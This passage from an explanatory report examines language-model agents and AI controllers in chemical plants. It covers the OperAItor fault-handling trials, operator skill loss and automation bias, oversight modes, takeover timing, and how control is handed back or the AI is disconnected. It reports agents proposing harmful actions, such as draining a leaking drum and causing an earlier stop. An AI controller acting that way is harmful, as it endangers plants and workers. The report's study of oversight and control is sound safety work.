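Agents could also handle faults while a plant is running, which is now mostly the operator's job. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this on a simulated plant in which a reactor makes acetone and a ten-tray distillation column purifies it. Eight ordinary control loops hold the process steady. The plant has 22 alarms, five pumps that each have a spare, and eleven interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant. The agents cannot change or bypass the interlocks.

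When monitoring software detects unusual behaviour, a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and a database supplies facts about the equipment involved. A language model then proposes up to three commands. It can propose changing a setpoint within a fixed range, changing the feed rate, starting a spare pump, operating auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or doing nothing, but it cannot set valves directly.

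The 20 scenarios consist of ten single faults and ten combinations, such as a failed pump together with a faulty pressure sensor. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop, and the total loss was $399,000 compared with running without faults. The number of stops is more informative than the total loss, because $360,000 of that loss comes from the researchers' assumption that each stop costs $20,000.

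The researchers tested four fairly small language models with five ways of handling a proposed action. With no check, the software carried out any valid command. With a "judge", a second call to the same language model reviewed the proposal. With a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, the software simulated the proposal's effects over the next 30 minutes. The last two options used fixed rules, either alone or with a simulation.

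| Check on the proposed action | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 stops | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the three more capable models, the agent alone provided most of the benefit. Without any check, each cut the stops from 18 to seven and the loss to about $165,000. The best combination, GPT-5 nano with fixed rules, had five stops and a loss of $134,000. Because the researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

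Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did worse with a judge than with no check. Its stops rose from 13 to 15 and its loss from $290,000 to $329,000. A judge built on the same model may share its mistakes, and it can reject an action that would have helped. GPT-5 nano also did worse with a judge in a separate series of runs, in which it could act every five minutes for as long as it detected a fault. It had nine stops with no check, eleven with a judge, and five with either the digital twin or the fixed rules.

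Some agents did worse than doing nothing. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the condenser was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drew off more liquid and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. In another, an agent kept adjusting the feed rate and reactor pressure to cope with a failing vent valve. The plant kept running through the fault, but the changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum later ran low enough to stop the plant. Giving the models more information about the process did not reliably help. In several extra trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining.

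### How the fixed rules check an action

The rule-based check requires the agent to submit a record with every proposed command. Suppose an agent on the invented column sees the pressure rising and proposes to reduce the feed. The check goes through these steps:

1. **Record.** The software confirms that the record is complete and its references are valid.
2. **Evidence.** The agent must cite facts such as the pressure reading and the alarm. Each has to appear in a log that the software compiles from the plant's own data. The language model's diagnosis does not count as evidence.
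3. **Hazard.** The record must identify the danger that the action addresses, here overpressure, and give the required details.
4. **Permission.** The software checks whether the agent may give this command in the plant's current condition. An agent may not change setpoints after an emergency stop, for example. The record must also show that the agent followed the operating procedure, has enough confidence in the action and, for riskier commands, has a plan for recovering if it goes wrong.
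5. **Consequences.** In the version with simulation, the software projects the next 30 minutes with and without the action. It rejects an action that would cross a safety limit or bring the plant much closer to one.

For an upper limit, the last step measures closeness as follows:

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The column normally runs at 10 bar and trips at 13, so a predicted pressure of 11.5 bar, halfway between the two, gives a margin of 0.5. The software rejects an action if the lowest margin in its projection is more than 0.2 below the lowest margin projected for doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves a margin of 0.6, the software rejects an action that would reduce it to 0.3, even though the column would stay below 13 bar.

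If the software rejects a proposal, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try again up to three times. If the software rejects all four proposals, the plant receives no new command and its ordinary controls keep running.

The first four steps check an action's justification but not its physical effect, so a harmful action can pass. They also depend on how well engineers wrote the rules. In a separate test, the check blocked 12 of 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals.

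The rules may have helped Llama 3.2 3B more by prompting useful actions than by blocking bad ones. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Having to fill in the record may have led it to choose a specific command, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from those of the planning step and the repeated attempts.

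### When no single action is enough

In four of the 20 scenarios, the condenser loses cooling, the same kind of fault as in the invented column. For these, the researchers simulated each available action: starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, releasing gas from the reactor, turning on emergency cooling, and changing the column's temperature setpoints. No single action kept the plant within its safety limits. The best remaining choice was to escalate, which in a real plant might mean calling an operator or starting a controlled shutdown. A combination of actions or extra equipment might still have worked.

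Limits on an AI controller can have a similar effect. Under the DCS limits on the invented column, the AI controller needs five minutes to cut the steam from 10 tonnes an hour to 9, the lowest setting allowed. That reduction is far too small to make up for the lost cooling, so the pressure would still reach the 13-bar trip in under seven minutes. The column needs a separate trip partly because the limits that reduce the harm from a bad decision also stop the controller from cutting the steam enough in an emergency.

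In a real plant, agents would also have to decide while the process keeps running. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agents worked. GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with the digital twin. Qwen3 8B, running on the researchers' own computer, took more than five and a half minutes with the digital twin. That would be too slow for the invented column, where the operator has four minutes between the alarm and the trip.

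The digital twin also had an unrealistic advantage because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the plant's true condition, including the faults. A real twin has to estimate that condition from sensors, some of which may be faulty, and its equations never match the equipment perfectly. Despite the twin's advantage, the three more capable models in the main series of runs did no better with the twin as a check than with no check.

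The language models were also far weaker than the best available in late 2026. Those stronger models might diagnose the faults better and choose better actions, but they could not supply equipment or permissions that the plant lacks.

### How consistent frontier models are

A plant also needs a model to get the same problem right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question several times. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all.

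Small differences in accuracy on single tries became large ones when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on single tries and 92.4 per cent on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 and 63.0 per cent, although refusals to answer account for a few points of its drop.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter test fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent at its low setting, which uses much less reasoning. A quick answer during a plant upset may therefore be less reliable.

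The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and the tested models answered them without tools or any process to control, so these percentages are not failure rates for industrial control. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. An agent avoids many such errors if it receives pressures and temperatures as numbers instead of reading gauges through a camera.

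Still, the results help explain why a high average score is not enough for control. In a control loop, an isolated mistake often does little harm because the next measurement shows its effect and the controller can correct it a minute later. But a mistake that recurs under the same conditions pushes the process in the same direction every time. Across the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

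An average also gives very little weight to rare events. If the column's cooling fails once a year, the ten minutes that follow make up about 0.002 per cent of the year's operating time. A controller could make the right decisions for the rest of the year and score 99.998 per cent, yet increase the steam during those ten minutes while the pressure was rising. Before connecting a controller to the steam valve, engineers therefore need to test it many times on cooling failures, stuck sensors and failed pumps, and report the results for each fault separately.

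## How the operator's work, skill and attention change

An operator who runs the invented column by hand spends much of a shift making small corrections. Before the AI was installed at Yokkaichi, operators there made a round of adjustments every 15 minutes. At that pace, the column's operator would make 48 rounds in a 12-hour shift. Once the AI controller takes over the steam and reflux, the operator makes none of these adjustments in normal running, but keeps most of the other work and takes on some new work.

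| Task on the column | Before closed-loop AI control | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine steam and reflux changes | Operator, every 15 minutes | AI controller, every minute |
| Start-up and planned shutdown | Operator | Operator |
| Alarms and faults | Operator | Operator, who must also work out how the AI is responding |
| Restoring the steam after a trip | Operator | Operator |
| Setting limits for the AI | No such task | Engineers and operators |
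| Judging whether the AI is working properly | No such task | Operator |
| Switching the AI off | No such task | Operator, who then runs the column by hand |

Operators can find it difficult to judge the AI's decisions. Suppose it raises the steam flow from 10 to 10.8 tonnes an hour over an afternoon. The incoming mixture may have become harder to separate, a temperature sensor may have drifted, or the model may be wrong. An operator who has not been adjusting the column, and so has not seen how it responded to each change, must work out the cause from the screens. To do that, the operator needs to know what data the AI receives. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) gives an example from a simulated chemical process supervised by a language model. In one scenario, the product missed its target grade by 13.6 mol per cent until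 the researchers gave the model one more calculated value, without changing the model or its instructions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

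The operator's remaining work includes taking over when the automation cannot cope. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation. But skill comes from practice, and the automation now does the work that used to provide that practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner. It is then hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from the operator's own corrections.

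The operator also knows less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly when an alarm sounds has no time for this.

People are bad at careful monitoring, even though it would help. Bainbridge points to research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

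Good automation can even hide a fault. Suppose dirt slowly builds up in the column's condenser. The AI controller cuts the steam slightly each day to keep the pressure at 10 bar, so the operator sees a normal pressure for weeks. When the steam reaches 9 tonnes an hour, the lowest setpoint that the DCS accepts, the AI can't cut it any further. The pressure starts to rise, and a problem that is weeks old looks new to the operator. Bainbridge proposes that the automation also monitor its own variables for unusual movements. On the column, an alarm could sound when the steam setpoint stays near either limit.

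Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed rules written by engineers. She already thought an operator could not check in real time that a computer was following its rules, because it worked faster and took more factors into account than a person could. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no written rules to check against, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

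### A scale for sharing the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to decide which tasks to automate and how far. They divide a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plant can automate each function to a different degree. Their ten-level scale for decisions and actions looks like this when applied to the column's steam setpoint:

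| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the possible setpoints |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Applies its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Applies it unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Applies it, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Applies it and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Applies it and decides whether to inform the operator |
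| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

The column's AI controller works at level 7 if the operator's screen shows every new setpoint. Restoring the steam after a trip stays at level 1, so one operator can work at both levels within an hour.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. On the column, an operator with good situation awareness would see the pressure at 11 bar, realise that the condenser had lost its cooling, and expect a trip at 13 bar in about four minutes.

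### Performance when the automation fails

The best-known attempt to measure these effects is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call their finding the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

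They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. For situation awareness it was −0.29, but of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, only five showed a loss with more automation, while four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

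The trade-off looked much sharper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, which is also the step from a forecast to a recommendation. In the experiments that included this step, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

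Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) got a different result with professional crews. In their study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the experiment did not show the expected effects on workload or the handling of failures. In a separate paper, they agree with another researcher that scales of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

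In their reply, Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, but dispute that the nuclear experiment was a proper test. The automation, which helped crews work through procedures, never failed during the experiment, although a valve in the plant did. The awareness measure was based on crews' judgments of how important various readings were, not on their knowledge of the readings at the time. With only eight crews, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

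The objection about the valve is strong, and it matters for the column. If the cooling pump stops while the AI controller works properly, the operator faces a plant fault with working automation, as the nuclear crews did. If the AI itself starts adding steam for no good reason, the operator's situation is closer to the one in the meta-analysis. An operator who handles one case well may not handle the other well, so a plant has to test both.

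### Relying on the automation too much

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation gave no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows bad advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving more steam while the pressure is rising. Under closed-loop control, the AI adds the steam itself and the operator has no advice to approve, so the main danger is an error of omission, in which the operator does not step in.

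People's stated trust is a poor guide to what they will do. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a study of ship navigators in which 82.5 per cent of cadets and 66.6 per cent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust. Many still kept relying on compromised systems, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the set-up. A control-room operator may have similar reasons to trust a controller that engineers have tested and managers have approved.

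Asking operators whether they trust the AI is therefore not enough. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research linking inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers recommend testing the people and the algorithm together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. For the column, that would mean running simulations in which the controller is sometimes wrong and recording how many operators notice, and how soon.

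### Experiments with AI advice in the control room

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to evaluate an AI adviser that combines a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning. According to the 2024 version of the paper, one group worked only with on-screen procedures. The other also had a suggestion box, which gave the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and the exact value to enter by hand.

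In the research team's trial with 48 volunteers, most of them students, the advice made people much faster in two scenarios. When the automatic control of a nitrogen valve failed, those with the adviser switched the valve to manual after an average of 107 seconds, against 276 seconds for those without it. In another scenario, the averages were 63 seconds with the adviser and 267 without. In the most complex scenario, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

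The group with the adviser scored lower on questions that tested their awareness during the task, though both groups rated their own awareness about the same after each scenario. Those with the adviser were less frustrated, but their overall workload was no lower.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for signs of strain in 41 participants. Pupils were smaller in the group with AI support (p = 0.0029), which they interpret as lower mental load. Differences in heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity were not statistically significant. Lower load is welcome if it frees the operator to think about the fault, but it could also mean the operator is thinking about the fault less, and pupil size cannot distinguish the two.

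These results partly match the 2014 meta-analysis, since performance improved while one measure of awareness fell, but they conflict with the nuclear experiment, where awareness rose. None of the experiments tested an AI that moved the valves itself, and the faults in the formaldehyde plant were in its equipment, not in the adviser.

*Novices as models of expert operators* argues that students can stand in for nuclear operators when researchers are looking for safety problems caused by workload. However, students cannot show how an expert's skill declines, because they have not yet acquired that skill.

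Operators are missing from much of the other research too. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) found that only 11 of the 25 studies they examined had involved users in assessing the system. They call for longer-term studies. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) likewise finds that theories of human involvement have advanced much further than field tests, and cites interviews showing that industrial experts experience trust and control differently from how academic papers describe them.

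### More warnings, and more false ones

AI can reduce the number of alarms by catching faults early, but it can also add alarms of its own. If software checks the column once a minute and gives a false alarm on one normal check in a thousand, it will give about 526 false alarms a year. If ten real faults occur in that year and the software catches them all, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are genuine. An operator could reasonably learn to ignore these alarms, and then miss a real fault.

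CISA and its partners warn that AI alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further human error. In their worked example on predictive maintenance, they require false alarms to be rare and each alarm to come with enough context to act on. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that a continuous stream of AI alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their response. Neither source measures how often these problems occur.

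A closed-loop controller can cause similar trouble without sounding an alarm. In the simulated chemical process, an AI supervisor could avoid nearly every trip while intervening in two-thirds of normal disturbances, often breaking operating limits and losing product. Each unnecessary intervention gives the operator another change to interpret. A plant should count these interventions as well as trips, because counting trips alone would miss the problem.

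### Skill, staffing and the people who do the job

CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skill as a risk of relying on AI, but give no measurements of it. The record at Yokkaichi is also inconclusive. People who had adjusted the valves by hand before 2022 could still draw on that experience, which new recruits lacked. Bainbridge saw the same danger in the automated plants of her time, which depended on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not have. Years of trouble-free running may therefore be weak evidence of how a later crew would cope.

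Automation also creates pressure to give each operator more equipment. Suppose the invented plant puts one person in charge of three columns because AI runs them all. This works on most days, but the columns share a cooling-water supply, and when the pump stops, the pressure rises in all three at once. The operator still has four minutes between alarm and trip, but that is now only 80 seconds per column. Staffing based on the average workload leaves too few people to handle faults that affect all the equipment at once.

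Some plants may instead move the supervision of AI to a specialist. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one person monitors many AI maintenance alerts for many machines. This excludes the plant operators, who know those machines best. Alternatively, operators can run the workflow themselves and use what they know from the job to correct and improve the AI's findings.

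Suppliers tend to see a reduction in manual work as a benefit, as Aramco and Yokogawa did at the Fadhili gas plant. Workers sometimes agree. Google's operators complained that carrying out the AI's advice took too much effort, and they no longer had to do so once the AI had direct control. But Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She described a job without opportunities to practise as "very boring but very responsible". Workers who lost skill also lost status, and some insisted on high pay as the last sign of that status.

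*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed ship's officers and other maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. They were generally positive and valued help with decisions, but worried about unreliable AI, overreliance and the loss of expertise. Openness to the technology did not clearly differ with age, so reluctance among older staff is a poor explanation for these worries.

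AI's effects on health are harder to separate from those of other changes in control rooms. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* cites a 2024 stress report in which energy supply had the second-largest rise in mental stress of all the industries surveyed. About 45 per cent of employees, especially control-room staff, reported more stress than two years earlier. The figures do not show how much of this is due to AI. *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study* notes that control-room research mostly uses simulations and studies short-term errors. It instead models how information overload could lead to chronic illness.

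Bainbridge cites a preliminary study from 1979 in which operators had less stress and better health when the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through good automation. Operators also tended to be healthier when the process was complex and less healthy when it was fast. This suggests that a controller that keeps the column steady could make the job healthier, provided operators can still understand and influence what it does.

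### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This may reduce the steam saving only modestly. If operators at Yokkaichi took over for one hour in twelve and used steam at the same rate as before the AI, the saving would fall from 40 per cent to about 37. Manual practice in normal running helps operators stay skilled at making adjustments, but it gives them no experience of a cooling failure, which might happen once a year.

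Operators need a simulator to train on. According to Bainbridge, a very basic one can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires one that closely matches the plant. She argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. A plant that trained its AI in a simulator already has much of what it needs to train operators, but any error in that simulator could mislead both the operators and the AI.

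The maritime review reports that scripted simulations improve people's performance in dangerous conditions. But in the survey of navigators, 20 per cent were neutral and 5 per cent disagreed when asked whether training had helped them judge how far to trust the automation. Drills in which the simulated sensors and AI are always right may strengthen misplaced trust, so instructors should include frozen sensors and a faulty AI controller without warning trainees. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

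Explaining automation's actions to operators does not always help them. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear in their third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures itself. An AI agent that works through a fault is closer to the third experiment, so a running commentary on its actions may not keep operators informed. Checking the commentary also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

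Another approach, adaptive automation, hands tasks back to the operator or takes them away as conditions change. On a quiet night, the AI might leave the reflux to the operator to keep them engaged, and take it back when several alarms sound. Software that responds to the operator's condition has to measure it reliably. In the experiment by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, only pupil size clearly separated the groups with and without AI support, but small pupils could mean either a comfortable workload or fading attention. Handing back tasks on a fixed schedule requires no such measurement and gives every operator regular practice.

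## Whether a person can take back control in time

An operator can prepare for a scheduled takeover of the column. But when the cooling-water pump stops, the operator has four minutes between the alarm and the trip, and may need some of that time to find out what the AI has been doing. Whether four minutes is enough depends partly on the operator's role, which can range from approving every action to setting limits in advance.

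### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen, writing in March 2026 about AI in critical infrastructure, distinguish four modes of human oversight. The table lists the tasks they assign to each mode and adds the closest match on the invented column.

| Mode | Person's role | Tasks they assign to it | On the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds, stopping cascading electrical failures | No AI task; the pressure trip also acts without a person, but contains no AI |
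| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | Steam and reflux setpoints, every minute |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network | Restoring the steam after a trip, if the AI proposes it |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery | Setting the range of 9 to 11 tonnes of steam an hour |

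A bad action goes ahead if a supervisor on the loop is distracted, whereas a distracted approver in the loop delays a good action. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one installation to use several modes at once and switch between them as conditions change.

They base these assignments on argument and earlier literature, without testing whether a supervisor can override the AI in time. They accept that people are too slow to balance a grid, and require built-in safeguards there instead. But they assign steady operation to a supervisor, even though it can also turn into an emergency within minutes.

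### The timing condition

A person can prevent an accident only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision and action + plant response < process safety time

Plant response is the time the process takes to react after the valve has moved. All the times must also start from the same moment. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a standard that starts the clock at the fault, but their own formula starts it at the alarm:

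time available = (hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of change

For the column, this is (15 − 11) / 0.5, or eight minutes. The alarm sounds two minutes into the ten, so a plant that times its operators from the alarm has to compare their times with eight minutes.

The next table compares two operators, using illustrative times counted from the fault. One has been following the column closely. The other sees the pressure rising and the AI changing the steam, and must first find out whether the AI is causing the problem or responding to it.

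| Step | Alert operator | Operator who must first check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 2 min | 2 min |
| Operator notices it | 10 s | 30 s |
| Operator finds the cause | 50 s | 6 min |
| Operator decides what to do | 20 s | 1 min |
| Operator switches off the AI and closes the steam valve | 20 s | 30 s |
| Pressure stops rising | 40 s | 40 s |
| **Total** | **4 min 20 s** | **10 min 40 s** |

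The alert operator stops the rise at about 12.2 bar, below the 13-bar trip. The other operator misses the ten-minute limit, and the trip shuts off the steam while that operator is still looking for the cause. If that operator spent five of the six minutes of diagnosis checking the AI, a screen that made the AI's recent changes obvious could cut the total to 5 minutes 40 seconds, just ahead of the trip.

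An earlier alarm would also help. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises plants to set alarm levels so that operators have time to respond before conditions get worse. Lowering the pressure alarm from 11 to 10.5 bar would give the operator one more minute but could cause more false alarms. An alarm on the cooling-water flow would give nearly two more minutes and directly indicate the cause.

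Experiments give some idea of how much automation delays a takeover. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and for the other half, it moved conflicting aircraft apart itself. In both groups, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts. The students whose software acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve those six conflicts, although they resolved about as many of them.

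Twelve seconds would make little difference on the column. But the students only had to spot a conflict on a map in front of them, whereas the column's operator may have to reconstruct an hour of the AI's decisions. The students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point by which they rated their workload above their own average on a ten-point scale.

Well-organised alarms can help a person keep control after taking over. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant by hand after its automatic controls failed. In the hardest scenario, alarms flooded the screen and the volunteers had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time allowed for a colleague to repair the cooling. Fewer failed when the system prioritised the alarms (p = 0.034), even though they did not switch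 to manual control any sooner. Prioritisation made no significant difference to the number of failures in two easier scenarios.

Real columns can leave operators very little time. Akintoye and Harrow simulated a column in a para-xylene plant that normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, trips at 0.9 and has a design limit of 5.3. They blocked the vapour outlet and timed the rise in pressure. They also timed a compressor overheating and a column base running low on liquid. In all three cases, the operator would have had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for responding to a safety alarm. They concluded that these alarms could not count as effective layers of protection. By that standard, the invented column's operator should still try to stop the pressure rise, but the plant's safety calculations should not assume that the operator will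 succeed.

### When approving each action works

Approval works best when the plant is safe while the operator decides. After the column trips, its steam is off and the pressure is no longer rising, so the operator can spend half an hour checking the cooling pump before approving a restart. If the column trips twice a year, these checks take one hour of the operator's time per year.

Waiting for a person can also reduce mistakes. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* describes a robot that closed valves in an average of 105 seconds when fully automatic, and 174 seconds when it had to wait for a person to mark its route. The fully automatic mode failed to reach its goal more often. The extra 69 seconds may be worthwhile when the valve isn't urgent, but during a cooling failure on the column, the pressure would rise by almost 0.6 bar in that time.

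Approval becomes a formality when the reviewer cannot properly assess what happens or change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. At 20 seconds per pair of setpoints, an operator in charge of three columns would spend the whole shift on approvals.

AI companies report a similar problem with software agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. These companies sell agents, so they benefit commercially from fewer interruptions, but the column's workload supports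 their point.

On the column, the AI could change the steam freely between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour but would need approval to go outside that range. The DCS should enforce these limits, because an AI that assigns high confidence to a wrong action will not flag it as uncertain. For the few decisions that still need approval, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people judge for themselves before they see the AI's advice, asking them for reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of their approvals.

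Some faults are too fast for either approval or override. If the column's pressure rose by 5 bar a minute instead of half a bar, it would reach the design pressure 48 seconds after the alarm. The alert operator in the example needs 100 seconds from the alarm to close the steam valve, so only automatic protection could act in time.

### How control changes hands

Even an operator with enough time can take back control only if the AI system allows it. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a person or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning. It requires a controllable system to show its state well enough for someone to control it, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

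ISO/IEC treats a transfer of control as a handover of control points, the places where someone can give the system an instruction, such as a switch or a setpoint. One party releases them and the other takes them over, and the takeover can include a confirmation. On the column, a complete handover might go like this:

1. The operator checks whether the AI is active, what it has changed recently and whether it has reached a limit.
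2. The operator requests control of the steam and the reflux.
3. The DCS stops accepting setpoints from the AI.
4. The DCS confirms on the screen, separately for steam and reflux, that the operator has control.
5. The operator closes the steam valve.

The steam keeps flowing as before until the last step. Research on automated driving often stops timing the takeover earlier. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. A plant that measured takeovers this way might count a click on the screen as a success while the pressure was still rising.

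Confirmation matters because a transfer can fail halfway. For example, the DCS might return control of the steam to the operator while a software fault leaves the AI in control of the reflux. If the operator then cuts the steam by hand, the AI changes the reflux in response, and the column behaves in a way the operator cannot explain. The confirmation should come from the DCS because it controls which setpoints reach the valves, whereas a message from the AI server could be out of date if the server has crashed.

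ISO/IEC calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because communications have failed. It also counts uncertain states as unsafe, and notes that developers of deep-learning systems cannot identify every possible state in advance. The operator therefore needs a way to disconnect the AI that works whatever the AI does. On the column, this could be a switch in the DCS that blocks all setpoints from the AI.

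### What happens to the plant when the AI stops

When the operator disconnects the AI, the column still contains boiling liquid and feed keeps flowing in. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects of changing a system's state are irreversible, and names material processing and manufacturing as fields where this needs particular care. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a robot partway through an action can create risks of its own. He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault. A plant owner might disconnect the AI because of a suspected network intrusion while the column is running normally.

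Suppose the feed to the column has increased. The AI is raising the steam in small steps and would normally raise the reflux a few minutes later. The operator switches the AI off when the steam has reached 10.6 tonnes an hour and the reflux has not yet changed. The plant then has four main options.

| Fallback | What happens next | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the outputs | Steam stays at 10.6 tonnes, reflux at its old setting | Too little reflux for the extra vapour, so the product becomes impure; nothing responds to later changes |
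| Return to conventional control | The ordinary temperature controller sets the steam again | A sudden jump in steam, or a controller that copes poorly with the column |
| Switch to manual control | The operator sets steam and reflux | An operator who is busy or out of practice |
| Shut down fully | Steam and feed stop | Lost production, disruption to connected equipment and a difficult restart |

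Freezing the outputs may be acceptable for a few minutes in steady operation, but not in a cooling failure.

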